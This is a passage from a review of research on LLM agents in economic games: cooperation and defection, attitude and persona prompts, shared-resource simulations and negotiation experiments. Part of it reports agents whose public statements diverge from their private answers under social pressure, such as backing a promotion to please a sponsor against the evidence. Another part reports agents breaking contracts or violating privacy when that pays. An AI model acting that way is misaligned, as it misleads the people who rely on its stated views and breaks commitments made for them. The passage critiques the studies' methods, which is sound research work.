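### Evidence of intention

An agent may defect to gain points, to test its partner, or because it expects an attack. Researchers often can't identify the motive from the moves alone, so they also look at what the agent writes.

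In the game between two payoff-maximising agents where cooperation broke down after a defection in round 6, the defector described its move in its reasoning as a "calculated risk" to "probe the opponent's strategy". Tirapongprasert and colleagues could not have distinguished this from plain greed by looking only at the moves. The reasoning text is good evidence that the agent considered testing its opponent, but weaker evidence that this caused the defection, since a model can write a reason that has little to do with its choice.

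Some methods help identify what causes a model's decision. Tirapongprasert and colleagues measured the model's probability of defecting, and its estimate of which opponent it faced, after every sentence of reasoning. This locates the sentence at which the decision shifts. A stronger test is to replace part of the reasoning and see whether the action changes, as researchers have done with pricing agents.

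Asking for reasoning can change what the agent does. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that Llama-3-70B cooperated in every round of a prisoner's dilemma when the prompt asked only for the name of an action, but defected almost every time when asked to reason step by step first. The prompt also stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium, which may have guided the reasoning. Either way, this reasoning can't explain why the model cooperated when asked only for an action.

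Relying on a single quotation is especially risky. Affonso illustrates Claude Opus 4.6 with a response in which it cooperates just after the other player has defected, but by Affonso's own figures, Claude did that less than 5% of the time.

Some researchers measure cooperation from a model's internal activity instead of its text. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos converted the activity at successive layers into a provisional choice between the two actions. In all three models they examined, the late layers pushed strongly towards cooperation, and the final layer reduced that push by different amounts. They report that the size of this reduction matches how the models behave when they reason step by step. But their comparison counts Llama-3-70B's distance of 0.00 as full cooperation, when on their scale it means full defection. After correcting this error, the model whose internal reading most favoured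 cooperation was one that almost never cooperated.

Researchers can also compare what an agent says in public with what it says in private. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) ran 750 debates with ten models. In each debate, two copies of a model discussed a promotion, a bill or a manuscript for five rounds. The prompts did not tell them to agree, persuade or win. Before each public statement, the agent also gave an off-the-record answer, which it was told the other agent would never see.

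With no added pressure, the first agent's private and public positions differed in 2.8% of turns. When the prompt mentioned a past favour or future dependence that made public agreement useful, the figure rose to 39.9%. Added context that supported the agent's own position produced a difference in only 0.5% of turns, so prompt length didn't cause the rise. The models varied widely under pressure, with Gemini 3.1 Pro's positions differing in more than 90% of turns and Claude Opus 4.6's in about 9%. One agent privately explained that it had backed a promotion partly to "honor my sponsor's influence", although it thought the evidence was insufficient.

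This is strong evidence that the audience changed what the agents said. It doesn't establish that the private answer is what the model believes, and Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues don't claim that it does. Both answers are responses to prompts, and a model trained on many novels may have learned what people tend to confess in private.

Researchers can also compare what an agent announces in a game with the move it makes next. Suppose A had promised before round 9 to cooperate. Its defection in that round would break the promise, but A might have changed its mind after making it. A private plan to defect, written before the promise, would be much better evidence of deception.

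Researchers often use a second model as a judge because reading thousands of such texts takes a long time. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* uses one to classify the reasons agents give for cooperating or defecting. This can measure how often each type of reason appears, but it doesn't make the text more reliable evidence of what caused the choice, and the judge adds errors of its own. If the judge also sees the final move, it may infer a selfish motive from a defection. Hiding the move and having people label a sample of the same texts would reveal much of this error.

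### Cases where the obvious label is wrong

Mutual cooperation can be collusion. Suppose two sellers play the invented game, where cooperating means charging a high price and points are profit. Together they earn 6 if both charge the high price and 2 if both undercut, while customers gain 5 from the high price and 10 from the low one. At the high price, the sellers have a cooperation rate of 100%, a welfare share of 100% and no payoff gap. But customers get half the benefit they would get at the low price, and the total for sellers and customers is 11 instead of 12. A welfare measure has to include everyone the game affects, but the payoff table usually lists only the players.

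Defection can be a misread rule. The FAIRGAME experiments use penalties, which the agent should keep low:

| | Other picks A | Other picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent picks A** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **Agent picks B** | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

Since these are penalties, A is the selfish choice and B the cooperative one. If a selfish agent mistook them for rewards, it would pick B, and the researchers would record it as a cooperator. An agent that made the same mistake but wanted both players to do well would pick A and be recorded as a defector.

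Huynh and colleagues make this mistake themselves when they describe 10 as the most tempting payoff in this table, which is true only if the numbers are rewards. They also suspect that Claude 3.5 Haiku tried to maximise its penalties when the prompt was in Vietnamese and the numbers were small, because it often chose A. But an agent trying to do that would choose B, which gives it the larger penalty whatever the other player does. An agent that often chose A may have understood the rules and defected, or it may have misread the penalties as rewards and tried to cooperate. Similar confusion might explain why some models in the follow-up cooperated more when told to be selfish.

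Han and colleagues' program records a defection when it can't find an action in the agent's reply after three attempts, so a recorded defection may not be the agent's choice. They set a limit of 2% on such cases, which keeps the effect small.

Finally, an agent that seems highly trusting may be gullible. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative, which was catastrophic for them when many of the other players were hostile. An agent that always cooperates looks very trusting, but its cooperation doesn't depend on how its partner behaves. A better measure of trust is how much more risk an agent takes with reliable partners than with unreliable ones, which is zero for an agent that cooperates with everybody.

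A model that seems forgiving may instead be failing to follow the game. Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2 play an opponent that always defects. With the whole history in its prompt, Llama 2 learned to defect within about ten rounds, then gradually returned to cooperating and did so fully after round 50. When the prompt contained only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting to the end. Because the opponent behaved the same way in both cases, Llama 2 most likely lost track of the longer prompt.

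### Controls that tie behaviour to wording

Agents may behave differently after a change in their instructions for reasons other than the wording. The most basic control is to test whether they understand the game. Fontana and colleagues asked their models about the rules (such as the smallest number of points a player can score in one round), the history of play and the current totals. Accuracy was mostly between 80% and 100%. With an earlier prompt, Llama 2 had to add up the scores itself and did so badly, so they put the totals in the prompt.

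Such a test can catch an agent that has misread the payoffs, but an agent that passes may still fail to use that information when it plays. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) looks for gaps between what models observe, what they believe about the other player and what they do.

Neutral action names help to distinguish a response to the payoffs from a response to familiar words. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos started from a standard prisoner's dilemma and changed the prompt step by step. These are the first player's cooperation rates in games between copies of the same model:

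| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named game | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Without the statement of the equilibrium | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Without the name of the game | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| With different payoff numbers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| With actions called Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

For the three larger models, the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" affected behaviour far more than anything else. The smallest model seems to have defected because it recognised the named game, since it cooperated much more when the same payoffs appeared without the name. With neutral action names, many of the rates are close to chance, so the change removed a habit of cooperating but did not reveal skilled play. On 48 randomly generated games, Qwen2.5-72B came close to an equilibrium in 42% and Llama-3-70B in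 none.

*Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the story of the two prisoners but swaps the prison sentences attached to "cooperate" and "defect". A model that bases its answers on the stated rules should swap them too, while one that relies on memory of the usual game will answer as before.

Neutral names can introduce a bias of their own. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, where the actions are Blue and Yellow, Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round. But the prompt always lists Blue first, and Blue always means cooperation, so a model that just picks the first option would also cooperate in every round. Affonso avoids this problem by naming the actions with a pair of letters drawn from six pairs and randomising the order of the two letters.

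Changing the size of the payoffs is a useful check because, in theory, multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves the best choices unchanged. Han and colleagues multiplied their penalties by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000, and all five models changed their behaviour. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate varied by 8 percentage points across the ten sizes, and Grok 4.20's by 64, from 27% to 91%. The average over the five models varied by only 15 points, because some models' rates rose where others' fell. An effect of wording that appears at one payoff size may therefore disappear at another.

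Experimenters can vary the language for the same reason, but a translation may change the task. In the Arabic and Chinese versions of the FAIRGAME prompt, the table lists penalties while the goal is to maximise a reward. Han and colleagues kept this error so that their prompts would match the published ones, and they treated the five languages as five different prompts. The same caution applies to claims that a language makes models more or less cooperative, including the earlier finding about Arabic.

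A fair test also needs more than one kind of opponent, because how a model plays against copies of itself may not predict how it responds to a defector. The three larger models in the study by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos cooperated in every round with their own copies and with one another. When paired with Llama-3-8B, which defects, all three soon defected nearly every time.

Varying how long partners stay together tests whether agents respond to the main reason a self-interested player has to cooperate, which is the prospect of playing the same partner again. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* compares models with people in an experiment, who cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 29% when partners changed. Most of the models cooperated about as much in both cases, or more with changing partners, so they don't seem to have responded to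 this incentive.

A study needs enough separate games, because rounds within a game depend on one another. Suppose that 20 games of ten rounds produce an average cooperation rate of 50%, with half the games stuck in full cooperation and half in full defection. Treating the 200 rounds as independent gives a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. But only the 20 games are independent, so the standard error is actually about 11 points. Han and colleagues avoid this mistake by resampling whole games to calculate their uncertainty. Affonso ran each leading model only once against each opponent in each game, so the estimates for a single pairing are weak even though the full dataset contains 826,990 decisions.

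To measure the effect of a goal, an experimenter has to change the goal and nothing else. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos provide a good model with their step-by-step prompts, although they did not vary the goal. Affonso planned to vary the goals, cover stories and personalities in the prompts, but did not run those conditions at scale. The resulting comparison of 25 models therefore provides little evidence of how any of them would respond to a different goal.

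## Telling agents to be selfish, cooperative or rational

An attitude instruction, such as "be selfish" or "be cooperative", describes how an agent should approach a game but doesn't specify a move. If an agent told to be selfish cooperates, it may have misunderstood the word, or it may have understood it and worked out that cooperating would earn it more. An average cooperation rate can't separate these explanations. Experimenters can help separate them by using a game in which selfishness has only one sensible meaning, or a partner whose strategy they control.

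### Role descriptions for GPT-3.5

*The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2024) reports one of the first large tests of attitude instructions, run on three versions of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in 2023. Phelps and Russell wrote three role descriptions for each of four attitudes. The altruistic roles included "a selfless philanthropist", the cooperative ones "a diplomatic negotiator", the competitive ones "a ruthless equities trader" and the selfish ones "a shrewd businessperson". Control agents got a neutral description or none.

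Each agent played a six-round prisoner's dilemma, presented as a choice between two investment projects, with payoffs of $7, $5, $3 and $0. It faced four scripted partners in separate games. One always cooperated, one always defected, one played tit-for-tat, and one played suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens by defecting. The agents also played the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money with another, who has no say. Phelps and Russell randomly varied details such as capital letters, the order of the options and the partner's pronoun, so that the results would not depend on one phrasing.

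| Attitude | Cooperation in the dilemma | Share given in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperative | 62% | 38% |
| Control | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | 34% | 3% |

With GPT-3.5, agents given different attitudes ranked in the same sensible order in both games, but the differences were much clearer in the dictator game. Selfish and competitive agents gave almost nothing, while altruistic agents typically gave half, so the model's responses seem to reflect what the words mean. A selfish dictator does best by keeping the money, whereas the most profitable move in the repeated dilemma depends on the partner.

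A purely selfish agent that knew its partner's script should defect in all six rounds against a partner that always cooperates or always defects. Against either version of tit-for-tat, it should cooperate for five rounds and defect in the last. With the ordinary version, this earns $32, compared with $22 for constant defection. Averaged over the four partners, it would cooperate 42% of the time, compared with 41% for the selfish agents in the experiment.

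The match is a coincidence, because the agents did not adjust correctly to their partners. They cooperated about as little with the suspicious tit-for-tat partner as with the constant defector, although a single cooperative move would have led the suspicious partner to cooperate. Only the June 2023 version of the model cooperated significantly more with ordinary tit-for-tat than with the partner that always cooperates, as a shrewd player should. Still, cooperating 41% of the time can be consistent with selfishness.

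Phelps and Russell themselves drew opposite predictions from their descriptions of selfish and competitive agents, which also suggests that the word "selfish" doesn't settle how to play this game. In their informal account, selfish agents would sometimes cooperate to win a partner's trust and then exploit it, while competitive agents would nearly always defect. In their formal hypotheses, selfish agents cooperate least. The results fit the informal account better, since competitive agents cooperated less than selfish ones. This order also makes sense in theory, because an agent that steadily cooperates with tit-for-tat earns money but doesn't get ahead of its partner.

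The cooperative agents responded to their partners, but not quite as tit-for-tat would. All three versions of the model cooperated more with ordinary tit-for-tat than with suspicious tit-for-tat, but they treated the suspicious version much like a constant defector. A true tit-for-tat player would cooperate in three of the six rounds with the suspicious partner and in only one with the defector. The control agents behaved much like the cooperative ones in the dilemma, so the cooperative roles mostly described what GPT-3.5 already did without them.

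The behavior of altruistic agents varied more between model versions. With the November 2023 model, they cooperated at least 75% of the time with every partner, even one that always defected. With the two older versions, they cooperated less with partners who defected. Phelps and Russell had predicted unconditional cooperation, and they think the newer model has a better working understanding of altruism.

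The prompts also gave every agent a competing objective. In the dilemma, the prompt told even the altruists that the object was "to earn as much money as possible", and in the dictator game it was "to earn money for yourself". The agents were also asked to make decisions consistent with their role. An altruist that kept half the money may have been compromising between these instructions.

Some games are missing because the model refused to play or gave an invalid answer. In the dilemma, this removed about 14% of the competitive games and 4% of the cooperative ones. The control group lost about 15%, so reluctance to play a ruthless character is probably not the main reason competitive games are missing. Still, the groups are not perfectly comparable.

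### "You are selfish" at ten payoff sizes

Much newer models, when told to be cooperative or selfish, sometimes do the opposite of what the instruction seems to mean. In their payoff-size experiments, Han and colleagues gave each agent one extra line, either "You are cooperative." or "You are selfish", translated into the language of the prompt (English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese or Arabic). They tried all four pairings of the two attitudes, and no agent saw its partner's line.

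The agents play the FAIRGAME dilemma, with its penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, at all ten payoff sizes. The game is presented as a criminal interrogation.

The table gives the cooperation rate with the cooperative line minus the rate with the selfish line, in percentage points. A negative number means the selfish line produced more cooperation.

| Model | No penalty above 1 | Some penalty above 1 |
|---|---|---|
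| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +58 | +68 |

At the two smallest payoff sizes, all five models in the main analysis cooperated more when told to be selfish. At the eight larger sizes, Claude and Gemini 3.5 cooperated less when told to be selfish, as expected, while Qwen and Grok still cooperated more. The instruction made no clear difference to GPT at these larger sizes.

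Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the sixth model, followed the instruction at all ten payoff sizes. Han and colleagues report it only in their supplementary material because its provider offered it as a preview, so other researchers may not be able to test the same model again. They didn't base this choice on the model's results, but leaving it out changes the average. At the larger payoff sizes, the cooperative line lowered cooperation by an average of about 11 points across the five main models, but raised it by about 2 points when the sixth was included.

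### Misreading the word or misreading the game

Qwen shows the reversal most clearly. Across all payoff sizes, it cooperated 7% of the time when told to be cooperative and 80% when told to be selfish. Vague wording can explain why an agent told to be selfish sometimes cooperates, since cooperation can raise its own payoff in a repeated game, but it doesn't explain well why an agent told to be cooperative defects 93% of the time.

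Han and colleagues suspect that the word "cooperative" is ambiguous in this story. A prisoner can cooperate with a partner in crime by keeping quiet, or with the police by talking. If Qwen interpreted the word in the second sense, agents told to be cooperative would betray their partners.

But this doesn't explain the selfish agents' 80% cooperation rate. Half of their games were against partners with the cooperative line. Those partners cooperated only 7% of the time overall, so they must have defected at least 85% of the time in these games. Even if selfish agents always cooperated with one another, they would need to cooperate in about 60% of rounds against these defectors to average 80%. Cooperating with a defector raises an agent's own penalty from 6 to 10, so a selfish agent that understood the penalties would have a strong reason to stop cooperating.

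Qwen may have interpreted each attitude correctly but treated the penalties as rewards, which would explain the behavior of both sets of agents. A selfish agent would then always pick the option that the researchers count as cooperation, and a cooperative agent would aim for mutual defection.

This remains a hypothesis, because Han and colleagues checked that their program scored the moves correctly but did not test whether the models understood the penalties. The agents also had little chance to notice if they had misunderstood them. One model's answers averaged only about two tokens (words or parts of words) across 40,000 decisions, which left no room for written reasoning.

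The story and the attitude line stay the same when the payoffs are scaled, so they can't explain the effect of payoff size on their own. Claude's response to the cooperative line went from −23 points at a factor of 0.1 (penalties of 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1) to +21 points at 0.25 (penalties of 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5). Both sets of penalties include decimals, so the presence of decimals alone can't explain the change. Perhaps small penalties are easier to mistake for rewards, because numbers up to 1 are unusual as prison terms but common as probabilities and scores, where more is often better.

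Han and colleagues propose four other explanations, which could all be partly right:

- The story, the goal and the attitude line stay fixed while the numbers change, and models may differ in how much weight they give each part. This would fit the way the attitude line's effect changes with payoff size.
- Models may process small decimals differently from whole numbers. However, when the researchers wrote Gemini 3.5's payoffs with three decimal places instead of two, its cooperation changed by only about 1 percentage point. Changing the size of the payoffs from a factor of 0.1 to 1 shifted it by about 10 points.
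- Companies train their models to follow instructions in different ways. This could help explain why Qwen and Grok reversed the attitude at every size.
- Models may have learned from human text to link large numbers with importance. People's responses to higher stakes are usually modest, though, so a model would have to be copying them in a distorted form.

Small changes to the prompt would distinguish between the main explanations. If models misread penalties as rewards, stating the payoffs as rewards should remove the reversal. If they take "cooperate" to mean cooperating with the police, dropping the interrogation story should remove it. Han and colleagues also suggest ranking the outcomes instead of giving numerical payoffs.

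The existing data may allow a partial test. If misread penalties cause the reversal, it should be stronger in Chinese and Arabic, because the prompts in those languages mistakenly mention a reward in the goal.

The older results from GPT-3.5 also suggest that the problem lies more in the setting than in the vocabulary. Phelps and Russell used dollar earnings and an investment story, and their much weaker model responded in the right direction. But they also used fuller descriptions. "Skilled at finding mutually beneficial solutions" gives a negotiator a clearer aim than the word "cooperative" alone. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these differences helped.

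### Two meanings of "rational"

"Rational" may be even less precise than "selfish". In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models in game-theoretic scenarios. Different model families responded in opposite ways when told to be rational. An operator relying on this instruction could therefore get the opposite of the intended effect after switching to another company's model.

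One possible cause is that "rational" has at least two defensible meanings in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. On the standard account, a rational player defects because defection dominates. On a rival account, it should cooperate if the other player is likely enough to choose alike. Let *q* be the probability that both players make the same choice. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation then has the higher expected payoff when

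$$3q \ge q + 5(1-q),$$

which means when *q* is at least 5/7, or about 71%. Two copies of the same model could easily pass that threshold. Critics of this reasoning reply that the agent's choice doesn't cause the other player's choice, so the correlation gives it no reason to cooperate.

Za and colleagues have evidence that models respond to correlations between their own choices and another player's. Agents sometimes cooperate more with copies of themselves, but in controlled experiments they cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy. Their cooperation depended on whether the other player would probably choose as they did, not on loyalty to copies. If an instruction to be rational makes one model rely on this correlation and another dismiss it, the two could move in opposite directions even though both understand the word.

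In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the two meanings of "rational" usually lead to the same choice, because the players have no joint gain to reach. Affonso found that models from different companies behave alike in competitive games but differently in cooperative ones. So telling an agent to be rational may be fairly safe in a zero-sum game, but its effect may be much less predictable when the agent has to work with others.

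Za and colleagues also tried to predict such differences by observing a model in 5 to 10 calibration scenarios and then forecasting its behaviour in others. The forecasts reached an average R² of 0.51, and 0.70 at best. R² is the share of the variation in behaviour that the forecasts account for, so 1 would be perfect and 0 would be no better than always guessing the average. At 0.51, the typical error is about 70% as large as it would be with that constant guess. This is good for so few scenarios, and the method could help identify a model that reacts strangely before anyone deploys it, but it isn't accurate enough to replace testing the instruction in the actual task.

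### Characters with a life story

Many developers give an agent a whole character instead of a single attitude. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 Portuguese characters, each with a name, an age and a short background. Beatriz is a psychology student who forgives easily. Pedro sells cars and always puts his own financial gain first. Hugo had a harsh upbringing and retaliates if someone betrays him.

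Four small open models played all 20 characters in a 15-round game against GPT-4.1 mini. In each round, the players talked and then chose Split or Steal at the same time, with the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs. The opponent's prompt set the length and style of its conversation but gave it no strategy.

Both players split in about 74% of rounds, and one player stole from a splitter in fewer than 11%. Two of the models, phi4 and Ministral 3, split in nearly every round of most games, so their characters can't have affected their moves much. Two Gemma models varied their play more.

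Leon and colleagues grouped the characters by personality, using classifications from Claude Opus 4.6. The prosocial group and the principled group, which contains mostly dutiful characters, were the most consistently cooperative. The self-interested characters stole more often. The analytical group had the lowest rate of mutual splitting and exploited the opponent most.

That last result is weak evidence about analytical characters. The group contains only Rita, who is emotionally detached, and André, a student who loves to gamble and prefers a large win to a safe one. With four models and two randomness settings, the pair account for 16 of the 160 games, and André's taste for risk may matter more than any interest in analysis. The principled group also includes Marta, who trains to win and always wants to be ahead. An experimenter who expected her to play like a competitive trader would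 have put her in a different group.

The opponent is another complication because it had no fixed strategy and could respond to a character's conversation as well as to its moves. Agents running on Ministral often announced their choice at the end of a message, so the opponent could react before choosing. Leon and colleagues recommend that future studies use a small set of fixed policies for the opponent. This would show whether a friendly character splits more or only persuades its opponent to split.

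Even an agent that played a selfish character perfectly might cooperate here, since Pedro earns 45 points if both players always split and only 15 if both always steal. His biography doesn't determine when he should end such profitable cooperation.

### Adding a moral consideration

An experimenter can also give an agent a moral reason to act well without telling it what kind of person to be. Piatti and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Cooperate or Collapse* with GovSim, a simulation in which several agents share a renewable resource for twelve months. Most models took far too much, often using up the whole stock in one step. No model kept the resource going in more than 54% of runs.

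The researchers then added a thought based on universalisation, the moral test of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Agents given this thought preserved the resource significantly better. But the thought also included the amount each agent could take before the stock began to shrink, and even an entirely selfish agent could have used that number to keep fishing.

Other results from GovSim suggest that the calculation mattered. Stronger models did better, and agents did better when they had to reason about only one variable. Many agents may have emptied the lake because they did not work out the consequences. If so, telling them to be kind or responsible would not have been enough. A fair test of the moral idea would compare it with a plain statement of the sustainable catch.

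In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann and colleagues (2025) used a simulation called MoralSim, which adapts the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game so that the most profitable action is also unethical, such as breaking a contract or violating users' privacy. They compared each game with a baseline that had no moral story.

The models did not consistently choose the ethical action. They differed sharply from one another, and more capable models were not generally more ethical. Their choices were strongly associated with the type of game and with whether the agent's survival was at stake.

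Better reasoning is less likely to stop agents from breaking contracts than to stop them from overusing shared resources in GovSim. An agent that empties a shared lake usually hurts itself along with the others, so it can do better by calculating more carefully. But if breaking a contract earns an agent more, it may have calculated correctly. The moral story gives it a reason to keep the contract and the payoffs give it a reason to break it, so its choice depends on its training unless its instructions rank honesty above earnings.

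## Instructions about bargaining style and team roles

An aggressive agent has more options in a negotiation than in a prisoner's dilemma, where it can do little except defect. It can open with an extreme offer, concede slowly or walk away early. It can also write ruder messages without changing its offers.

How much a negotiator can gain from a bargaining style depends on each side's reservation price, the limit beyond which that side would rather have no deal. If a seller will take no less than $10 and a buyer will pay no more than $15, both gain from any price in between, and bargaining decides only how they split the $5 difference. If the buyer will pay no more than $9, no bargaining style should produce a sale.

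### Aggressive bargaining in Project Deal

*Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic let its Claude models trade employees' belongings for a week in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Each person's answers shaped their agent's system prompt. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the messaging service Slack without consulting anyone. Each person had $100 to spend, and people handed over the real goods afterwards.

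Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The market that counted was an all-Opus one, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Across all four markets there were 782 sales, at a median price of $12.

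Some people wanted a gentle agent, including one who asked for it to come across as "nice and not a haggler" because the other side would be colleagues. Others wanted it to bargain aggressively, and one wrote "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Claude read all the interviews and labelled the instructions of about 41% of people as aggressive.

Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1, which could easily be chance. Aggressive buyers paid slightly more than other buyers, a difference that could also be chance.

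The table compares these estimates with the effect of having the stronger model. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from the p-values in Anthropic's footnotes.

| Outcome | Aggressive instructions | Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sells (percentage points) | +5.2 (−7.7 to +18.1) | +6.6 (−0.2 to +13.5) |
| Price a seller gets | +$0.95 (−$0.80 to +$2.70) | +$2.68 (+$0.30 to +$5.10) |
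| Price a buyer pays | +$0.56 (−$3.30 to +$4.50) | −$2.45 (−$4.40 to −$0.50) |

People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Across the two mixed markets, Opus and Haiku each sold the same 44 items once, and Opus got $3.64 more per item on average. A broken folding bike sold for $38 through Haiku and $65 through Opus, with the same seller and buyer both times.

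### How much the null result rules out

Anthropic concludes that the quality of the model mattered much more than the instructions. There is good evidence that the model mattered, but much weaker evidence that the instructions did not.

The estimated effects of aggressive instructions and of the stronger model, Opus, on the chance of a sale are nearly the same size, and neither is statistically significant. The data are compatible with aggressive instructions saving a buyer $3, which is more than the estimated benefit of Opus. Sellers' prices are the only outcome where the estimated effect of Opus is at the edge of the plausible range for aggression. So the experiment did not detect an effect of aggression, but an effect as large as that of Opus could have gone undetected.

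The difference in precision comes from the design. Anthropic assigned the models at random, and many people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, so it could compare the same person, and often the same item, under both. Each person's instructions stayed the same in all four markets, so to estimate the effect of aggression it had to compare different people with different belongings. Running the market four times did not increase the number of people.

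People also chose their own instructions. Someone who asks for hard bargaining may own more valuable things, or may not much mind keeping them. Such differences could hide a real effect of the instructions or create a false one.

Adjusting for asking prices can also make a more profitable sale look like worse bargaining. According to the footnote, Anthropic measured what fraction of the gap between a seller's minimum and asking price the agent captured, though the footnote gives the result in dollars, which is hard to reconcile with a fraction. If a seller with a $10 minimum asks $20 and gets $15, the agent has captured half the gap. If the same seller asks $30 and gets $18, the agent has captured only 40%, despite earning $3 more. The measure therefore counts against a high opening price, which is an old aggressive tactic.

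But the sellers set those asking prices themselves in the interview, so the agent didn't raise them in response to the word "aggressive". The adjusted figure measures any effect the instruction had beyond that of the asking price, and it shows no clear sign of one.

The setting was also low-pressure. The goods were cheap, the traders were colleagues, all the agents were Claude models, and Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive. Anthropic's footnotes cite a conflicting result from Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies do affect how well their agents perform.

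Poor instruction-following is an unlikely explanation. One participant, Rowan, asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent wept, tipped its hat and gazed into the sunset throughout. But it bargained in an ordinary way when it bought a folding bike. The seller asked for $75, the agent offered $55, and they settled halfway, at $65.

### MIT's tournament of negotiating prompts

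Vaccaro, Caosun, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a much larger experiment and found clear links between the wording of prompts and the results of negotiations. They invited people to write a prompt for a negotiating agent, then set the agents against one another. The competition drew 278 entrants. In the preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over a used table. In the final, 197 agents bargained over a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Every pair of agents did each exercise twice, swapping roles the second time, for a total of 180,098 negotiations.

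Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The system prompt began "Pretend that you have never learned anything about negotiation", then gave the agent's role, the scenario details and the entrant's text. In pilot tests, this opening made agents follow the entrants' advice more closely.

All the agents ran on the same model, so lasting differences between them had to come from the entrants' instructions. In the chair sale, the share of negotiations that ended in a deal ranged from 40% for the lowest agent to 86% for the highest. Each agent played 392 negotiations per exercise in the final, so chance alone would typically shift its rate by only two or three percentage points.

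To find out what distinguished the prompts, the researchers had GPT-4.5 score each one from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth covered friendliness, empathy and attention to the other side's needs, while dominance covered firmness and pressing one's own interests. One of the researchers scored a fifth of the prompts by hand, and these scores agreed fairly well with GPT-4.5's (0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect agreement).

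In the furniture sales, an agent's earnings were the amount by which the agreed price beat an alternative offer from a used-furniture store, or zero if there was no deal. In the contract negotiations, an agent could earn up to 3,500 points, and got 500 if the talks failed. The next table, calculated from the paper's regressions, shows how earnings changed when a score was 50 points higher. "n.s." means not statistically significant.

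| | Table | Chair | Employment | Rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth, all negotiations | +$6 | +$3 | +112 points | +226 points |
| Warmth, deals only | −$6 | −$1 (n.s.) | −33 points | −90 points |
| Dominance, all negotiations | −$1 (n.s.) | +$3 | +26 points (n.s.) | −17 points (n.s.) |
| Dominance, deals only | +$0.50 (n.s.) | +$4 | +28 points | +10 points (n.s.) |

Warm agents got slightly worse terms in the deals they made but earned more overall because they made more deals. The figures imply that an extra 50 points of warmth went with a deal rate about 8 percentage points higher in the employment negotiation and 13 points higher in the rental one.

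Warmth also did not help the two sides find better contracts. Among completed deals, it had no significant effect on their joint total in either contract negotiation. The paper associates warmth with creating more value, which is true on average, but the extra value came from avoiding failed talks.

The results for dominance are weaker than some summaries suggest. Dominance was associated with significantly higher earnings overall only in the chair sale. In the regressions, it had no significant effect on the deal rate in any of the four exercises, although Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, an article for MIT Sloan, that aggressive agents were more likely to end in an impasse. Impasse was instead associated with a lack of warmth. The paper does find that dominant agents had longer conversations, and that longer conversations more often ended without a deal,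 but failing talks may run long because nobody is agreeing.

A ruthless prompt is usually cold as well as dominant, which may explain the confusion. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), the press release for the published paper, describes an agent called The Art of the Deal that was told to "secure the best deal for yourself using ruthless tactics", without regard for fairness. Other agents routinely walked away, so it claimed little value. Therapist 2.0, which was told to put rapport above everything else and then to seek "every drop of value", did well on both counts.

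These are still correlations, because entrants chose their own wording, just as Anthropic's employees did. The people who wrote warm prompts may have been better negotiators or included other good advice. Among the 157 entrants who competed in both rounds, prompts became less warm and more dominant on average after the first results came in.

### Style, offers and the cost of walking away

Even taken at face value, warmth and dominance explain less of the prompts' effect than other features of the text do. Together, the two scores account for roughly a tenth of the variation in agents' average earnings in the furniture sales and about a quarter in the contract negotiations, judging by the paper's regressions and the spread of agents' averages.

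NegoMate, the prompt that won the competition overall, told its agent to work out its priorities, an acceptable price range, a walk-away point and the other side's likely interests before speaking, and to keep this reasoning hidden. The agent earned the most points in the contract negotiations, and its counterparts were among the most satisfied in the competition.
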